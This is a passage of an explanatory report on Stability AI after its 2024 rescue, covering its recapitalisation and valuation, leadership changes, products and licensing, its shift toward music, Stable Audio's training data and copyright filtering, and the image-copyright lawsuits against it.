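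Suppliers could probably give up the $300 million more easily than the $100 million, because they had not yet provided the service it was for. If a supplier releases a customer from a $10 million-a-year contract and rents the same machines to someone else for $9 million, it loses $1 million a year. AI chips were scarce, so suppliers could realistically find other customers. Amazon was much better placed to do so than Stability, which had hoped to rent out the machines it leased.

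At a conference that December, Akkaraju said he had made the deals through "alignment of interests" and that the other side saw the technology as "too important to the ecosystem to fail" (Hays, 2024, *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*, Fortune). He had a point, since many people rent cloud computers to run Stable Diffusion, and a cloud company can earn money from the model even when Stability does not. But the published weights would have stayed available after a bankruptcy, so only new versions depended on the company's survival, and several of the people who had built the old ones had left.

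"Alignment of interests" could also mean that suppliers received shares, or a promise of future business, in exchange for the debt. Akkaraju did not say. If they received shares, they traded the debt for part of the company rather than simply forgiving it.

### What happened to the earlier shareholders

The Information reported before the deal closed that it could lower Stability's valuation and would probably shrink the stakes of some existing investors, who had put in more than $100 million between them. Stability declined to comment on the valuation.

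Forge estimates that the company was worth $155.23 million after the round. This post-money valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares, so it includes the cash investors had just put in. Subtracting the $82.52 million of Series 1 gives a value of about $72.7 million before the investment, about 93 percent below the $1 billion valuation from September 2022.

On the same figures, the new shares made up 53 percent of the company. If Hodes, the co-founder, had kept his 15 percent stake until the rescue, it would have shrunk to 7 percent at most, worth about $11 million. His stake could have been even smaller, because the remaining 47 percent also has to cover staff share options and any shares the company gave to suppliers.

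Forge estimates these figures from certificates of incorporation, which state how many shares a company may issue, and a company does not always issue all of them. Even so, the estimate would have to be off by a factor of more than six for the valuation to still be $1 billion.

Earlier investors may have lost repayment rights as well as part of their stake in the company. Venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to recover their money before the founders and staff receive anything from a sale. Ray, Mueller and Bodle (2024), in *Down Rounds, Recaps and Pay to Play Provisions*, explain that a recapitalisation often converts old preferred shares into ordinary ones, or reduces the amount their holders can claim first. In a "pay to play" deal, this happens only to investors who refuse to put in more money.

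According to Forge, if Stability is sold, Series 1 holders can either take back what they paid or take their percentage of the price. If a buyer had paid $100 million soon after the round, the holders' 53 percent would have been worth $53 million, so they would have taken back their $82.5 million instead, leaving $17.5 million for everyone else. They would do better by taking their percentage only if the price were above $155 million. The round therefore left earlier shareholders with a smaller stake, and in a sale below that price they would also have received less than their percentage.

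It is unknown whether Stability's old preferred shares survived. Nasdaq Private Market lists several classes of shares from 2022 and 2023, the largest of which raised $70 million, but Forge lists no class earlier than Series 1. The company may have converted the old preferred shares into ordinary ones, or Forge may have no record of them.

Coatue and Lightspeed invested again, although Coatue's $4.9 million was only about a tenth of what it had agreed to invest in 2022. They may have been protecting their old shares under a pay-to-play rule, or thought the new price was low. What Intel received for its convertible note is also unknown, and neither Stability nor Forge names it among the investors.

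### New management and a change of control

*Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024), an announcement by the two men's law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson, says the transaction "will result in new leadership and control". Akkaraju became chief executive on 25 June, with a four-year appointment and a base salary of $500,000 a year, according to the document DL News saw. Wong and Laforte, who had run the company since March, returned to their roles as chief operating officer and chief technology officer.

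Parker became executive chairman, a title that usually means helping run the company as well as leading its board. Dana Settle, a co-founder of Greycroft, and Colin Bryant, the chief operating officer of Coatue, also joined the board. Coatue had given up its seat less than nine months earlier, during its dispute with Mostaque. Jim O'Shaughnessy, the outgoing chairman, remained an investor.

The film director James Cameron joined the board in September 2024. He knew the new management from Weta Digital, which worked on his *Avatar* films. Akkaraju told the December conference that he had phoned Cameron during the rescue negotiations to ask whether Stability "was worth looking at". Forge lists Cameron as an investor in Series 1, so all five directors either had their own money in the company or represented a firm that did. They therefore had a strong reason to watch the spending, but the board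 had no independent member to speak for the earlier shareholders. By August 2026 Thomas Laffont, a co-founder of Coatue, was on the board and Bryant was not.

Mostaque had resigned in March, but British filings still listed him as owning at least 75 percent of the company. According to Endole, an American company, Stability AI, Inc., replaced him on the register as the British company's controller on 28 October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Mostaque* (2024) says he had "given up his controlling shares". BNN Bloomberg's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Emad Mostaque* (2024) adds that neither he nor the company immediately responded to questions.

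Mostaque may not have sold his shares. Start-ups that move to the United States often ask shareholders to exchange their shares in the old company for shares in a new American parent. The filings would look the same whether he sold his shares, gave them up for nothing, or exchanged them and still owned part of Stability AI, Inc.

The new investors probably needed Mostaque's cooperation in June. The $51 million of shares issued by then would have been about 41 percent of the company, if the number of other shares was the same as in Forge's later estimate. At one vote per share, that was not a majority. Mostaque still had the votes that had prevented Coatue from removing him in 2023, so he could probably have blocked a deal he disliked. But the company owed more than it could pay, and his shares would almost certainly have been worthless in a bankruptcy.

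Nothing in the announcement suggests that the investors were buying a music company. Akkaraju called Stability "the backbone of the visual AI ecosystem" and talked about film studios. Parker mentioned music last in a list of markets, after images, video, 3D and voice. Complete Music Update expected the other directors to want Parker's advice on copyright, given his history with Napster and Spotify. That experience was immediately relevant because the suppliers' concessions did not settle the copyright suits against Stability.

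### "No debt" and "triple digit growth"

Akkaraju appeared with Settle at Fortune's conference in San Francisco on 9 December 2024, less than six months after the rescue. He said the company had "a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing" and that the business, which now focused on its API and on licensing its models, had "triple digit growth". Settle called the turnaround "a miracle". Both had money in the company, directly or through a firm, and had good reason to make it sound healthy to customers and future investors.

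The British company's accounts make "clean balance sheet" hard to accept without more detail. On 31 December, three weeks after he spoke, it had liabilities of £65.18 million (about $82 million) and assets of £23.47 million. Its cash rose from £3.29 million to £19.05 million during the year, but its liabilities also rose, by £9.32 million. If this company had owed the $100 million that suppliers forgave, its liabilities would probably have fallen sharply.

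Akkaraju could still have been right in a narrower sense. "Debt" often means only loans, while liabilities also include unpaid bills, tax and services that customers have paid for in advance. A large part of the £65.18 million may be money owed to the parent company, Stability AI, Inc. If the parent sold shares to investors and lent the proceeds to the British company, the British company's liabilities would rise even though the group as a whole had borrowed nothing. The old cloud bills may also have belonged to another company in the group. Endole's digest does not break the liabilities down, so Akkaraju's claim is possible but unproven.

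The growth claim is even harder to check. Triple-digit growth means that something at least doubled, but Akkaraju declined to disclose revenue. Hays's report does not specify which period the growth covered, or whether Akkaraju meant all sales or only some.

How much revenue doubling would bring in depends on the starting point. Revenue in the first quarter of 2024 was reportedly under $5 million, so doubling it would yield less than $10 million a quarter, compared with costs of about $35 million in that first quarter. If he meant double the revenue for all of 2023, which the company had forecast at $11 million, the result would be $22 million a year. Either would be an improvement, but the company could still lose money.

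The British company later reported turnover of £43.93 million (about $56 million) for 2024, far more than either calculation suggests. Endole gives no turnover for 2023, so the growth rate is unknown. Turnover can also include payments from a parent company for research or other services, and Endole's digest does not show how much came from customers.

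## What the company has sold since the rescue

Stability AI's British company reported turnover of about $56 million for 2024, but nobody outside the company knows which products it came from. Stability publishes what it offers and some of its prices. In 2022 it released a general image model and hoped customers of all kinds would find a use for it. By 2026 it was selling software, custom models and its employees' time, mainly to businesses that make advertising, games and music.

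### Five ways to charge

| Product | What the customer gets | What the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| API | Images, 3D objects or sound made on Stability's servers | A few cents per item |
| Self-hosted licence | Permission to run the models on its own computers | Nothing below $1 million of annual revenue, a negotiated price above it |
| Custom models | A model trained on the customer's own pictures | A negotiated price |
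| Professional services | Specialists who plan and set up the customer's use of AI | A negotiated price |
| Subscription | Brand Studio, a website for making and editing images | $50 a month, or a negotiated price for large teams |

An image made through Stability AI's API cost between 3 and 8 cents in August 2026, according to CostBench's *Stability AI API Usage Pricing*. Customers pay with credits they buy for a cent each. Stability AI's *API Price Update* (2025) set the price of removing a background at 5 credits, generating a 3D object at 10 and generating a piece of audio at 20. The most elaborate way of enlarging a picture, in which the model invents the missing detail, cost 60 credits.

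Stability would have to sell about 33 million images a month at 3 cents each to take in $1 million, and it would still have to pay for the computers that made them. Large customers also get discounts.

Under the same notice, Stability AI ended video generation through its API in July 2025. Customers could still run the video model themselves under a self-hosted licence, but they had to pay for the computing. Stability AI nearly failed over its cloud bills, so it has good reason to prefer this arrangement, in which each additional licence costs it almost nothing to supply once the model exists.

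Stability AI sells custom models to customers who need pictures of one particular thing. Its *The brands leading AI adoption don't just prompt for on-brand creative* uses an invented sock maker as an example. If an employee asks a general model for the firm's new autumn sock, the model will produce a convincing sock with the wrong pattern, because its training pictures did not include the real one. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, in which engineers train the finished model a little further on the customer's photographs until it gets the pattern right. The sock maker also gets its own version of Stability's image website, with a preset for the autumn campaign, so its employees do not have to describe the style every time.

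Stability also charges for the specialists' time, through a service called Stability AI Solutions. At its launch, Akkaraju said that companies needed "a partner, not just a platform". The service began with packages for marketing, advertising and design. Amazon, once Stability's largest known creditor, lists one of them, Brand Style, in its AWS online marketplace and promises customers fewer rounds of corrections.

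Services can bring in large contracts, but each new project needs more consultants, so they are harder to expand than software that every customer can download. Stability AI still plans to expand its professional services arm, one of three uses it named for the $76 million it raised in August 2026.

The subscription product, Brand Studio, was called Dream Studio until April 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Terms of Service* (2026). The 2022 version was for the general public, while Brand Studio is for professional teams. By July 2026 the Core plan cost $50 a month after a free trial. Subscribers can turn a sketch into an image, recolour it or place a product in a scene. Larger customers negotiate a price for custom models, shared brand guidelines and control over who can open each project. Even 20,000 Core subscribers would bring in only $12 million a year, slightly more than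 the whole company expected to earn in 2023.

Brand Studio also picks a model for each task, and The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Brand Studio for brand-consistent image generation* reports that it may pick another company's model over Stable Diffusion. Subscribers are then paying Stability partly for pictures made by competitors' models. This is good for subscribers, who want the best picture. But Stability presumably has to pay the competitor, and would have little reason to if its own image models were the best at everything.

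### Who has to pay to use the open models

Stability's 2022 licence let any company use Stable Diffusion permanently and for free. The community licence is dated 5 July 2024 (Stability AI, 2024), ten days after Akkaraju's appointment, and is free only for users with annual revenue below $1 million. Under it, small businesses no longer needed the $20-a-month subscription that the company had introduced in December 2023.

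The change followed the bad launch of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium that June. The model often produced deformed human bodies, and users also complained about its licence. Stability AI's *License Update* admitted "critical quality issues" and said that the training data had contained too few examples of some poses. It promised to improve the model and simplify the licence terms.

A design studio that earns $900,000 a year and uses Stable Diffusion in its work for clients must register with Stability but pays nothing. If another company under the same owner earns $200,000, the group's revenue is $1.1 million and the free licence ends, even if the studio made only $500 from AI images. Under the licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a collection of software licences, revenue from every source counts, including that of affiliated companies. Internal use also counts as commercial, so a large retailer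 must pay even if it never uses the images outside the company.

The studio would then have to ask for an Enterprise licence, which Stability may refuse at "its sole discretion". Stability says in *Select a license* that turning away a new customer would not fit its goals, but the contract does not oblige it to accept one. The price is negotiable, so a growing business can't tell in advance how much it will have to pay for the licence when its revenue reaches $1 million.

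Organisations of any size can use the models for pure research for free. Stability treats users as the owners of the pictures they make and lets them fine-tune the models. Users may not use a model or its output to build a new foundation model, meaning a general model with its own design that others could build on.

These terms close much of the gap that the 2022 licence left. A competitor that sells access to the models now needs a paid licence once its revenue passes $1 million, and Stability can cancel the licence of a user who breaks the terms. But the new licence does not cover the early versions of Stable Diffusion, which companies can still use for free. Stability also relies on businesses to report themselves, because it cannot see who is running a downloaded model.

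Some users objected to the company's claim that it still followed open-source principles. One argued in a Hugging Face thread, *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, that a revenue limit breaks those principles, which let anyone use software for any purpose. The objection is right about the term, and "open weights" describes these models better. The limit doesn't affect most hobbyists, but it determines whether Stability can earn anything from the businesses that use its work most.

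### Image, video and 3D models

Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in October 2024, was the new management's first major image model. Its three versions are Large, the faster Large Turbo, and Medium, which runs on ordinary gaming computers. Stability still called the family its latest base models in July 2025, and its licence page listed no newer image model in November 2026.

Two years is a long gap for this company, which released Stable Diffusion versions 1, 2, XL, 3 and 3.5 in the 26 months up to October 2024. The departure of Rombach and his colleagues in March 2024 is an obvious possible cause, and the new management may also have decided that another general image model would not make money. Stability may have trained newer models for individual customers without publishing them.

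People have kept downloading Stability's older models. In March 2025 the company reported over 270 million downloads of its models, and in August 2026 it reported more than 350 million of Stable Diffusion alone. It earns nothing directly from most of these downloads, and one person or automated program can account for many of them, so they are better evidence of continued use than of sales.

Stability's best-known 3D generation models turn a single photograph into an object that a designer can rotate. The photograph shows only one side, so the model predicts the rest based on similar objects in its training data. The result is usually a mesh, a surface made of many small triangles, with an image wrapped around it. A game artist could photograph a chair, generate a rough 3D version in seconds and correct it by hand, which may be quicker than building it from scratch.

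Stability AI said in October 2025 that Stable Fast 3D, TripoSR and Stable Point Aware 3D were among the ten most-liked models of this kind on Hugging Face. Likes show developers' interest but don't measure revenue. The company also makes what it calls 4D models, which generate views of a moving object.

### Advertising, games and film

WPP, the British advertising group that owns Ogilvy, announced an investment and a partnership with Stability on 5 March 2025. Neither company disclosed the sum. Tech.eu's *Ad giant WPP invests in Stability AI* (2025) cites sources who said the investment was part of an extension of the $80 million rescue round. Sifted's *Stability AI seeks to steady ship with fresh fundraise from WPP* (2025) cites earlier reports that Stability wanted another $30 million on top of about $50 million.

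Based on the share records, WPP and any others who joined the round after June 2024 invested about $31 million in total. WPP therefore probably invested no more than that, and possibly much less.

WPP gets Stability's models in WPP Open, the AI system its employees use. Stability AI (2025) said the two companies would also do research together, and that WPP's experience of real campaigns would guide how the models were developed. WPP (2025) planned to use the results for clients on streaming platforms and in interactive experiences, as well as in ordinary advertising. The amount WPP pays Stability is unknown. WPP was spending £300 million a year on AI and technology, so even a small part of that budget would matter to Stability.

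Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes *The Sims* and *Battlefield*, became a partner on 23 October 2025. EA (2025) said the agreement was meant to speed up its artists' and developers' work. Stability is placing its 3D researchers with these teams, a closer arrangement than selling a finished model.

One of the first projects is to generate materials for physically based rendering, a standard way of making surfaces in games look real. Each material consists of several images. One might record the colour of a brick wall and another its roughness. The game uses these images to calculate how the wall reflects light, so the same wall looks right at noon and by torchlight. An ordinary image generator tends to paint shadows into the colour image, and they stay there when the light in the game moves. Stability and EA want to generate textures whose colour remains accurate under any light.

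The other project is a system that previews a whole 3D environment from a series of written instructions. A designer could walk through a rough version of a castle before anyone spends weeks building it. Both projects are research plans, and neither company has named a game that uses the results. EA became a shareholder in Stability in August 2026, which suggests that it was satisfied with the first ten months or at least wanted to keep its access.

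Stability has better connections in film than in either of these industries. Besides Akkaraju and Cameron, its investors by August 2026 included the former Disney executive Kevin Mayer, the television producer Mark Burnett and the Hollywood agent Patrick Whitesell. The company offers film-makers image and video tools for tasks from storyboarding (sketching a plan of each shot) to colour grading (adjusting the colours in the finished film).

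Stability has many connections in Hollywood but has announced no partnership with a major studio. In August 2026 it named four strategic partners: EA, WPP, Universal Music and Warner Music. In December its home page displayed the logos of seven companies, two of them record companies and the rest technology companies such as Lenovo and HubSpot. Neither list includes a film studio, though studios may prefer not to advertise their use of AI.

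### Is Stability AI a music company?

Music has moved from the end of the company's list to the beginning.

| Date | How the company presented itself | Position of music or audio |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Parker's list of markets: images, video, 3D, voice, music | Last |
| March 2025 | Models in image, video, 3D and audio, for "visual media" | Last |
| October 2025 | Partners in gaming, marketing and advertising, music, and entertainment | Third of four |
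| July 2026 | Home page opens with Stable Audio 3 | First |
| August 2026 | Products for "music, gaming, and entertainment" | First |
| November 2026 | Licence page: image, video, 3D and audio tools | Last |
| December 2026 | Home page opens with Stable Audio; menu lists audio, image, video, 3D | First |

Stability began to put music first in its presentation of itself only after it released Stable Audio 3 in May 2026. It already had a music generator in 2023, and just before the WPP deal in March 2025 it announced a project with the chip designer Arm to generate audio on smartphones. But the WPP and EA announcements both described the company's work as visual media. Its alliance with Universal followed the EA deal in late October 2025.

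The newest models support the description too. The audio family reached its third version while the published image family stayed at 3.5, and the company withdrew video from its API. By December 2026, Brand Studio was also no longer in the site's menu. In July, Stability AI's home page, then titled *Stable Audio 3.0*, still had a panel for Brand Studio and another for training custom foundation models on a customer's visual data. Both panels were gone from the top part of the page by December, although this does not prove that Stability has stopped selling either product.

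The same December page, however, describes what Stability can do for customers in marketing, gaming and entertainment. All three descriptions are about images, video or 3D, and none mentions music. The company's summary for search engines calls it an "enterprise-ready creative partner" and does not mention music either. The menu still has separate pages for image, video and 3D models, so a visitor who ignored the banner could take Stability for a general supplier of AI to media companies.

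Stability's products are stronger evidence than its executives' statements. On 29 September 2026, Akkaraju predicted that all music-making would depend on Stability's tools within a year. Cheng, who reported the prediction, still introduced Stability as best known for its image tools. At the same event, Akkaraju said he found it "incomprehensible" to build tools for creators without involving them, a principle he applies to film and advertising as much as to music.

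Parker's pitch is closer to a real change of direction. 24matins reported on 4 October that he wanted Stability to make the standard tools for music professionals, and called the change "net", or clear-cut. But this was also an ambition, and both men were speaking about five weeks after the three major record companies had become shareholders, when they had good reason to emphasise music.

Stability is probably best described as a supplier of AI tools to media companies that has made music its leading product. "Music-focused" fairly describes what it has promoted since the middle of 2026, and probably its newest published models, but the term is too narrow for what the company sells. The WPP and EA partnerships mainly concern pictures and 3D, most of the prices on the API list are for images, and the consulting business began with advertising.

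Sales figures could change that judgement, but Stability has not published revenue or staff numbers by product. If music brought in most of the revenue, the wider range of products would matter little. Stability would be an image company with a prominent music project if music brought in only a tenth.

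## What the music models are trained on, and the copyright disputes

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on images from the web without asking their creators, but it was more careful with music from the start. In autumn 2022 Harmonai, a research group that Stability funded, released a music generator called Dance Diffusion, using only recordings that it considered free to use or that musicians had volunteered. Harmonai trained one version on piano performances, another on the work of a songwriter who publishes a song every day, and a third on the calls of Canada geese.

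Harmonai said it was cautious because diffusion models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so releasing one trained on copyrighted music could lead to a lawsuit. The same risk applied to Stable Diffusion, the image diffusion model that Stability had released only weeks earlier.

Practical circumstances probably mattered more. LAION had already collected billions of captioned images, and no start-up could have negotiated with all their owners. A music library could supply hundreds of thousands of recordings, with descriptions, under a single contract. Record companies also had a long history of suing technology firms, including Parker's Napster. Every recording carries two copyrights, so each unlicensed track could have brought complaints from two owners.

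### The AudioSparx agreement

Stability's first commercial music product, Stable Audio, followed in September 2023. Anyone could make tracks of up to 45 seconds for free, while subscribers could make 90-second tracks for commercial projects. Stability AI's *Announcing Stable Audio, a product for music & sound generation* named AudioSparx as the source of the training music. The AudioSparx library licenses music and sound effects to customers such as film-makers on behalf of the musicians who upload them. It also supplied written details of each track, such as genre, mood and tempo, from which a model learns to match words to sounds.

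The announcement promised "economic and creative value for all parties". The Decoder's *Stability AI Audio Team Leader resigns due to disagreement over fair use* reports that rights holders received a share of Stable Audio's revenue, but not its size or how AudioSparx divided it among musicians.

Contributors supposedly had a choice about taking part, but some public statements by the two companies suggested that musicians had to opt in, and others that they could opt out. An opt-out would let AudioSparx pass on every track whose owner did not object in time, rather than only those whose musicians had agreed.

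In December 2025, Jerry Anders, who records as Anders Manga, sued Stability and Navarr Enterprises, the company behind AudioSparx, representing himself. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musician Anders Manga (Jerry Anders) files pro se copyright complaint* (2025), he alleged that he had ended his relationship with AudioSparx and opted out of the Stability deal in 2025, and that a lawyer had also asked for his music to be removed from the training data. He claimed that the companies kept using it.

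On 23 March 2026, Chief Judge Martin Reidinger of the US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina dismissed the claim in *Anders v. Stability AI US Services Corp* (2026). He refused to reopen it on 6 May. Anders had given AudioSparx a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to sub-license his works "for all types of commercial and consumer uses". The agreement automatically enrolled new artists in every eligible outside distribution deal. They had ten days to opt out, after which they could leave only if AudioSparx allowed it.

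The judge found these terms broad enough to cover AI training and held that the companies' public statements did not narrow them. The two sides still dispute whether Anders had a reasonable chance to opt out, but the answer could not have changed the result.

AudioSparx's owner then asked for $52,152 in legal fees. The US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina refused, partly because the defendants may share the blame for the confusion about opting out. The judge also noted that Anders appeared to have earned less than $100 in royalties over ten years. That sum covers everything AudioSparx did with his music, so it does not show what Stability's deal paid.

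Stability therefore had permission from a company entitled to give it, which is a strong legal defence but weaker evidence that the musicians agreed. Anders's licence was ten years old, so it predated Stability AI. Other contributors on similar terms may have music in the training data without having made any decision about AI.

Withdrawing a recording from a library also achieves little once a model has been trained on it, because Stability would have to train a new model without the recording. Navarr told the court that it had taken Anders's music off its platform before he sued, but that would not change any model already trained on it.

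### What is in Stable Audio 3

Before 2026, Stability used AudioSparx's recordings only to train models that it kept on its own servers. It trained its downloadable models on recordings under Creative Commons licences, through which authors permit reuse in advance.

| Model | Year | Longest output | Training data | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio | 2023 | 95 seconds | AudioSparx | No |
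| Stable Audio 2.0 | 2024 | About 3 minutes | AudioSparx | No |
| Stable Audio Open | 2024 | 47 seconds | Freesound and Free Music Archive | Yes |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 2025 | About 3 minutes | AudioSparx | No |
| Stable Audio 3 | 2026 | 6 minutes 20 seconds | AudioSparx and Freesound | Small and medium versions |

The downloadable model was worse at music than Stable Audio 2.0. Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Audio Open*, measured how far each model's music was from real music, with lower scores being better. Stable Audio 2.0 scored about 71 and Stable Audio Open about 97. Stability's researchers had expected some loss from using only Creative Commons recordings. The Free Music Archive, the only all-music source, supplied just 970 of the 7,300 hours.

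With Stable Audio 3, Stability released weights trained on AudioSparx's recordings for the first time. This makes it even harder for a musician to withdraw, because the company cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

The medium and large versions learned from the following recordings, according to Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Audio 3*.

| Source | Licence | Recordings |
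|---|---|---|
| AudioSparx | Commercial licence | 806,284 |
| Freesound | CC-0 | 266,324 |
| Freesound | CC-BY | 194,840 |
| Freesound | CC-Sampling+ | 11,454 |

The two sources total 1,278,902 recordings, 63 percent of them from AudioSparx. The researchers first trained the small models on a mixture of both. They then finished training the music model on AudioSparx alone and the sound-effects model on a selection from Freesound, because sound effects had made the music less coherent.

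Freesound is a website where people share recordings of anything from a thunderstorm to a single piano note. Under CC-0, authors give up their rights. CC-BY allows any use as long as the author gets credit, and Stability publishes a list of credits for the Freesound recordings. CC-Sampling+, an older licence that covers less than 1 percent of the total, lets people rework a recording but restricts its use in advertising.

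The technical report for Stable Audio 3 lists no major label's catalogue in its description of the training data. Universal had formed an alliance with Stability about half a year before the release, but nothing in that description suggests that Universal's recordings were used. The model was probably trained mostly on library music, the kind used behind advertisements, rather than on well-known songs.

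### How the Freesound filter works

Anyone can upload recordings to Freesound, including songs they have no right to license. Stability's researchers looked for such recordings before training. They used PANNs, a program that labels sounds, to flag every recording in which it detected at least 30 seconds of music. They then sent the flagged recordings to an unnamed content detection company and removed those it identified as copyrighted.

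The researchers set PANNs to count a sound as music at a score of only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it should flag most recordings in which music is prominent. They chose this threshold using tracks from the Free Music Archive, and PANNs missed none of them. Most of what they removed was field recordings with copyrighted music in the background, some of which a quick listen might have missed.

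The obvious gap in the copyright screening is short excerpts. A 20-second clip of a hit song would never reach the detection company because it cannot contain the required 30 seconds of music. The Freesound recordings in the 2024 dataset average 48 seconds, while the Free Music Archive tracks average more than four minutes. "Loop" and "drum" are among the most common tags on the Freesound recordings, and a drum loop copied from a record may last only a few seconds.

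The filter could also miss music too faint for PANNs to recognise, or a song the detection company does not have on file. If someone uploads their own cover of a Beatles song, a service that matches recordings may find nothing, although the song's owners still have rights in it. The researchers describe this filter only for Freesound. With AudioSparx, Stability presumably relies on the library to make sure its contributors own what they upload.

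For Stable Audio Open, the researchers also checked whether the model repeated its training data. They generated sounds from 11,000 randomly chosen training descriptions and from the descriptions of recordings that appeared more than once in the data, which models are most likely to memorise. They listened to the results closest to real recordings and found no copies. But that model could generate only 47 seconds of sound at a time and was not trained on AudioSparx recordings, so the check provides little evidence about Stable Audio 3.

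Stability AI has documented its music data much better than most developers do, and the ruling against Anders supports its main licence. But the Freesound recordings could still include a copyrighted excerpt, so Evans and colleagues go too far when they write that people can use Stable Audio 3 "without legal concerns".

### Newton-Rex and the argument over fair use

Ed Newton-Rex led the team that made Stable Audio. Engadget's *AI music pioneer quits after disagreement over 'fair use' of copyrighted works* describes him as a classical composer who founded Jukedeck, an early AI music company, in 2012. He later worked for TikTok, which had bought Jukedeck. He joined Stability in November 2022 and resigned on 15 November 2023.

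Newton-Rex praised Stability for supporting Stable Audio, which was trained on licensed music, but he left because the company believed it did not need permission to train on existing works. Complete Music Update's *Stability AI's VP Of Audio resigns* (2023) explains that Stability considered such training fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Silicon Republic reports that Newton-Rex found many colleagues more "nuanced" than people at some competitors, but he could not change the "prevailing opinion".

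American judges consider four factors in a fair-use case: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. That autumn, Stability argued to the US Copyright Office that AI development is a socially beneficial use of existing works and a transformative one, meaning that the copying serves a new purpose.

In its strongest form, the argument for training on unlicensed pictures is that a model learns from them without keeping them. Stable Diffusion's weights fill a few gigabytes. If it learned from five billion images, as the artists suing Stability allege, that leaves about one byte per image, enough to store one letter of text. The model must therefore have learned mostly general patterns, such as how light falls on a face, which copyright does not protect. A human painter may study thousands of pictures without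 paying their owners. If developers had to license every picture, only the largest companies could afford to build such models, and nobody could download one for free.

Newton-Rex answered, in a statement quoted by Willison (2023), that generative models "can clearly be used to create works that compete" with the works they were trained on. For example, a small business that needs a photograph of a coffee cup can generate one instead of buying it from a photographer whose pictures helped to train the model. The photographer loses the sale whether or not the model kept a copy of any picture. Newton-Rex also thought that training without permission was morally wrong, whatever the law allowed.

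American courts have since given both sides some support. In a case against Anthropic, a judge called AI training on books "quintessentially transformative" and ruled it fair use, at least when the developer had obtained the books lawfully (JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library*). This is probably the best precedent for Stability, although pictures copied from websites differ from books a company has bought.

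Another judge also ruled for the developer, Meta, but only because the authors suing it had "made the wrong arguments". According to The Global Legal Post's *What Anthropic’s rejected appeal in AI case means for authors*, he thought they might have won by showing that AI-generated works would flood the market for theirs. Newton-Rex had made a similar argument.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court went further and rejected a fair-use defence. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that the court ruled for the publisher Thomson Reuters against an AI company that had copied protected material to build its training data. Trade bodies for American record companies and music publishers had backed Thomson Reuters. The decision weakens Stability's position but does not settle the cases against it, because the defendant had made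 a legal search tool, not a generator, and the ruling does not bind the California courts where Getty and the artists are suing.

### The lawsuits over images

Of the five known cases against Stability, only Anders's was about music. The other four are about pictures, so the company's music licences do not help it defend against them.

| Case | Works | Main claims against Stability | Latest known stage |
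|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images, Britain | Photographs | Stable Diffusion is itself an illegal copy | Getty lost on copyright and appealed |
| Getty Images, United States | More than 12 million photographs | Copying for training, and fake watermarks | Trial set for January 2028 |
| Andersen and others, United States | Artists' pictures | Copying for training, and distributing copies inside the model | Hearing set for February 2027 |
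| Evox Productions, United States | At least 100,000 photographs of cars | Copying for training | Suit filed |
| Anders, United States | Music recordings | Using his music after he opted out | Dismissed in March 2026 |

#### Getty Images in Britain

Getty, which sells photographs to publishers and advertisers, originally asked the High Court in London to rule on Stability's training of Stable Diffusion. It dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and British copyright law does not cover copying abroad. Getty also abandoned its claim over the pictures the model produced, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The court therefore never decided whether it is legal in Britain to train a model on someone else's photographs.

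Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which is normally used against people who deal in illegal copies made by others. A shopkeeper who knowingly imports pirated DVDs, for example, can be liable even if the copying took place abroad. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was like the DVDs because making its weights in Britain would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

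Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an illegal copy, but only if it stored a copy of the work. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not. Mills & Reeve point out that the model can still produce pictures nearly identical to ones it was trained on, which makes the distinction less intuitive.

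Getty did win a small part of the case, because some generated pictures carried versions of its watermarks, the marks a picture agency prints across unpaid images. CMS describe the trade mark infringements as isolated and historic, involving the iStock watermark and, in version 2.1, Getty's own.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Getty argues that a model can be an "infringing copy" without containing an actual copy, and the judge said the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

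A win for Getty would mainly threaten models that people can download. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability imports and distributes the weights in Britain only when someone downloads them. If a customer uses the model through a website, the weights stay on a server abroad, and Stability would presumably not infringe. Releasing open weights would then put Stability at a legal disadvantage to competitors that keep their models on their own servers.

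#### Getty Images in the United States

Getty can raise the training question directly in America. It filed its California case on 14 August 2025, alleging that Stability had copied more than 12 million photographs without permission. That is about a quarter of 1 percent of the five billion images in the artists' allegation.

Stability did not challenge Getty's central copyright claim when it asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. On 23 April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson also let Getty's trade mark and unfair competition claims continue. She dismissed one of seven counts, which accused Stability of supplying false copyright information through distorted watermarks. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from April 2026* (2026) explains that Getty had to show Stability intended to encourage or hide infringement. Getty instead appeared to accept that the watermarks were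 an accidental result of the model memorising some of its training data.

A recognisable watermark in a new picture could still help Getty with the rest of its case, because it suggests that the model kept something specific from the photographs and not just general patterns. This is true even if the company never meant to reproduce the watermark and so did not lie about who owns the picture.

Getty Images and Stability AI had until 19 October 2026 to try private mediation. If they do not settle, a jury trial will begin on 18 January 2028, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

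#### The artists' class action

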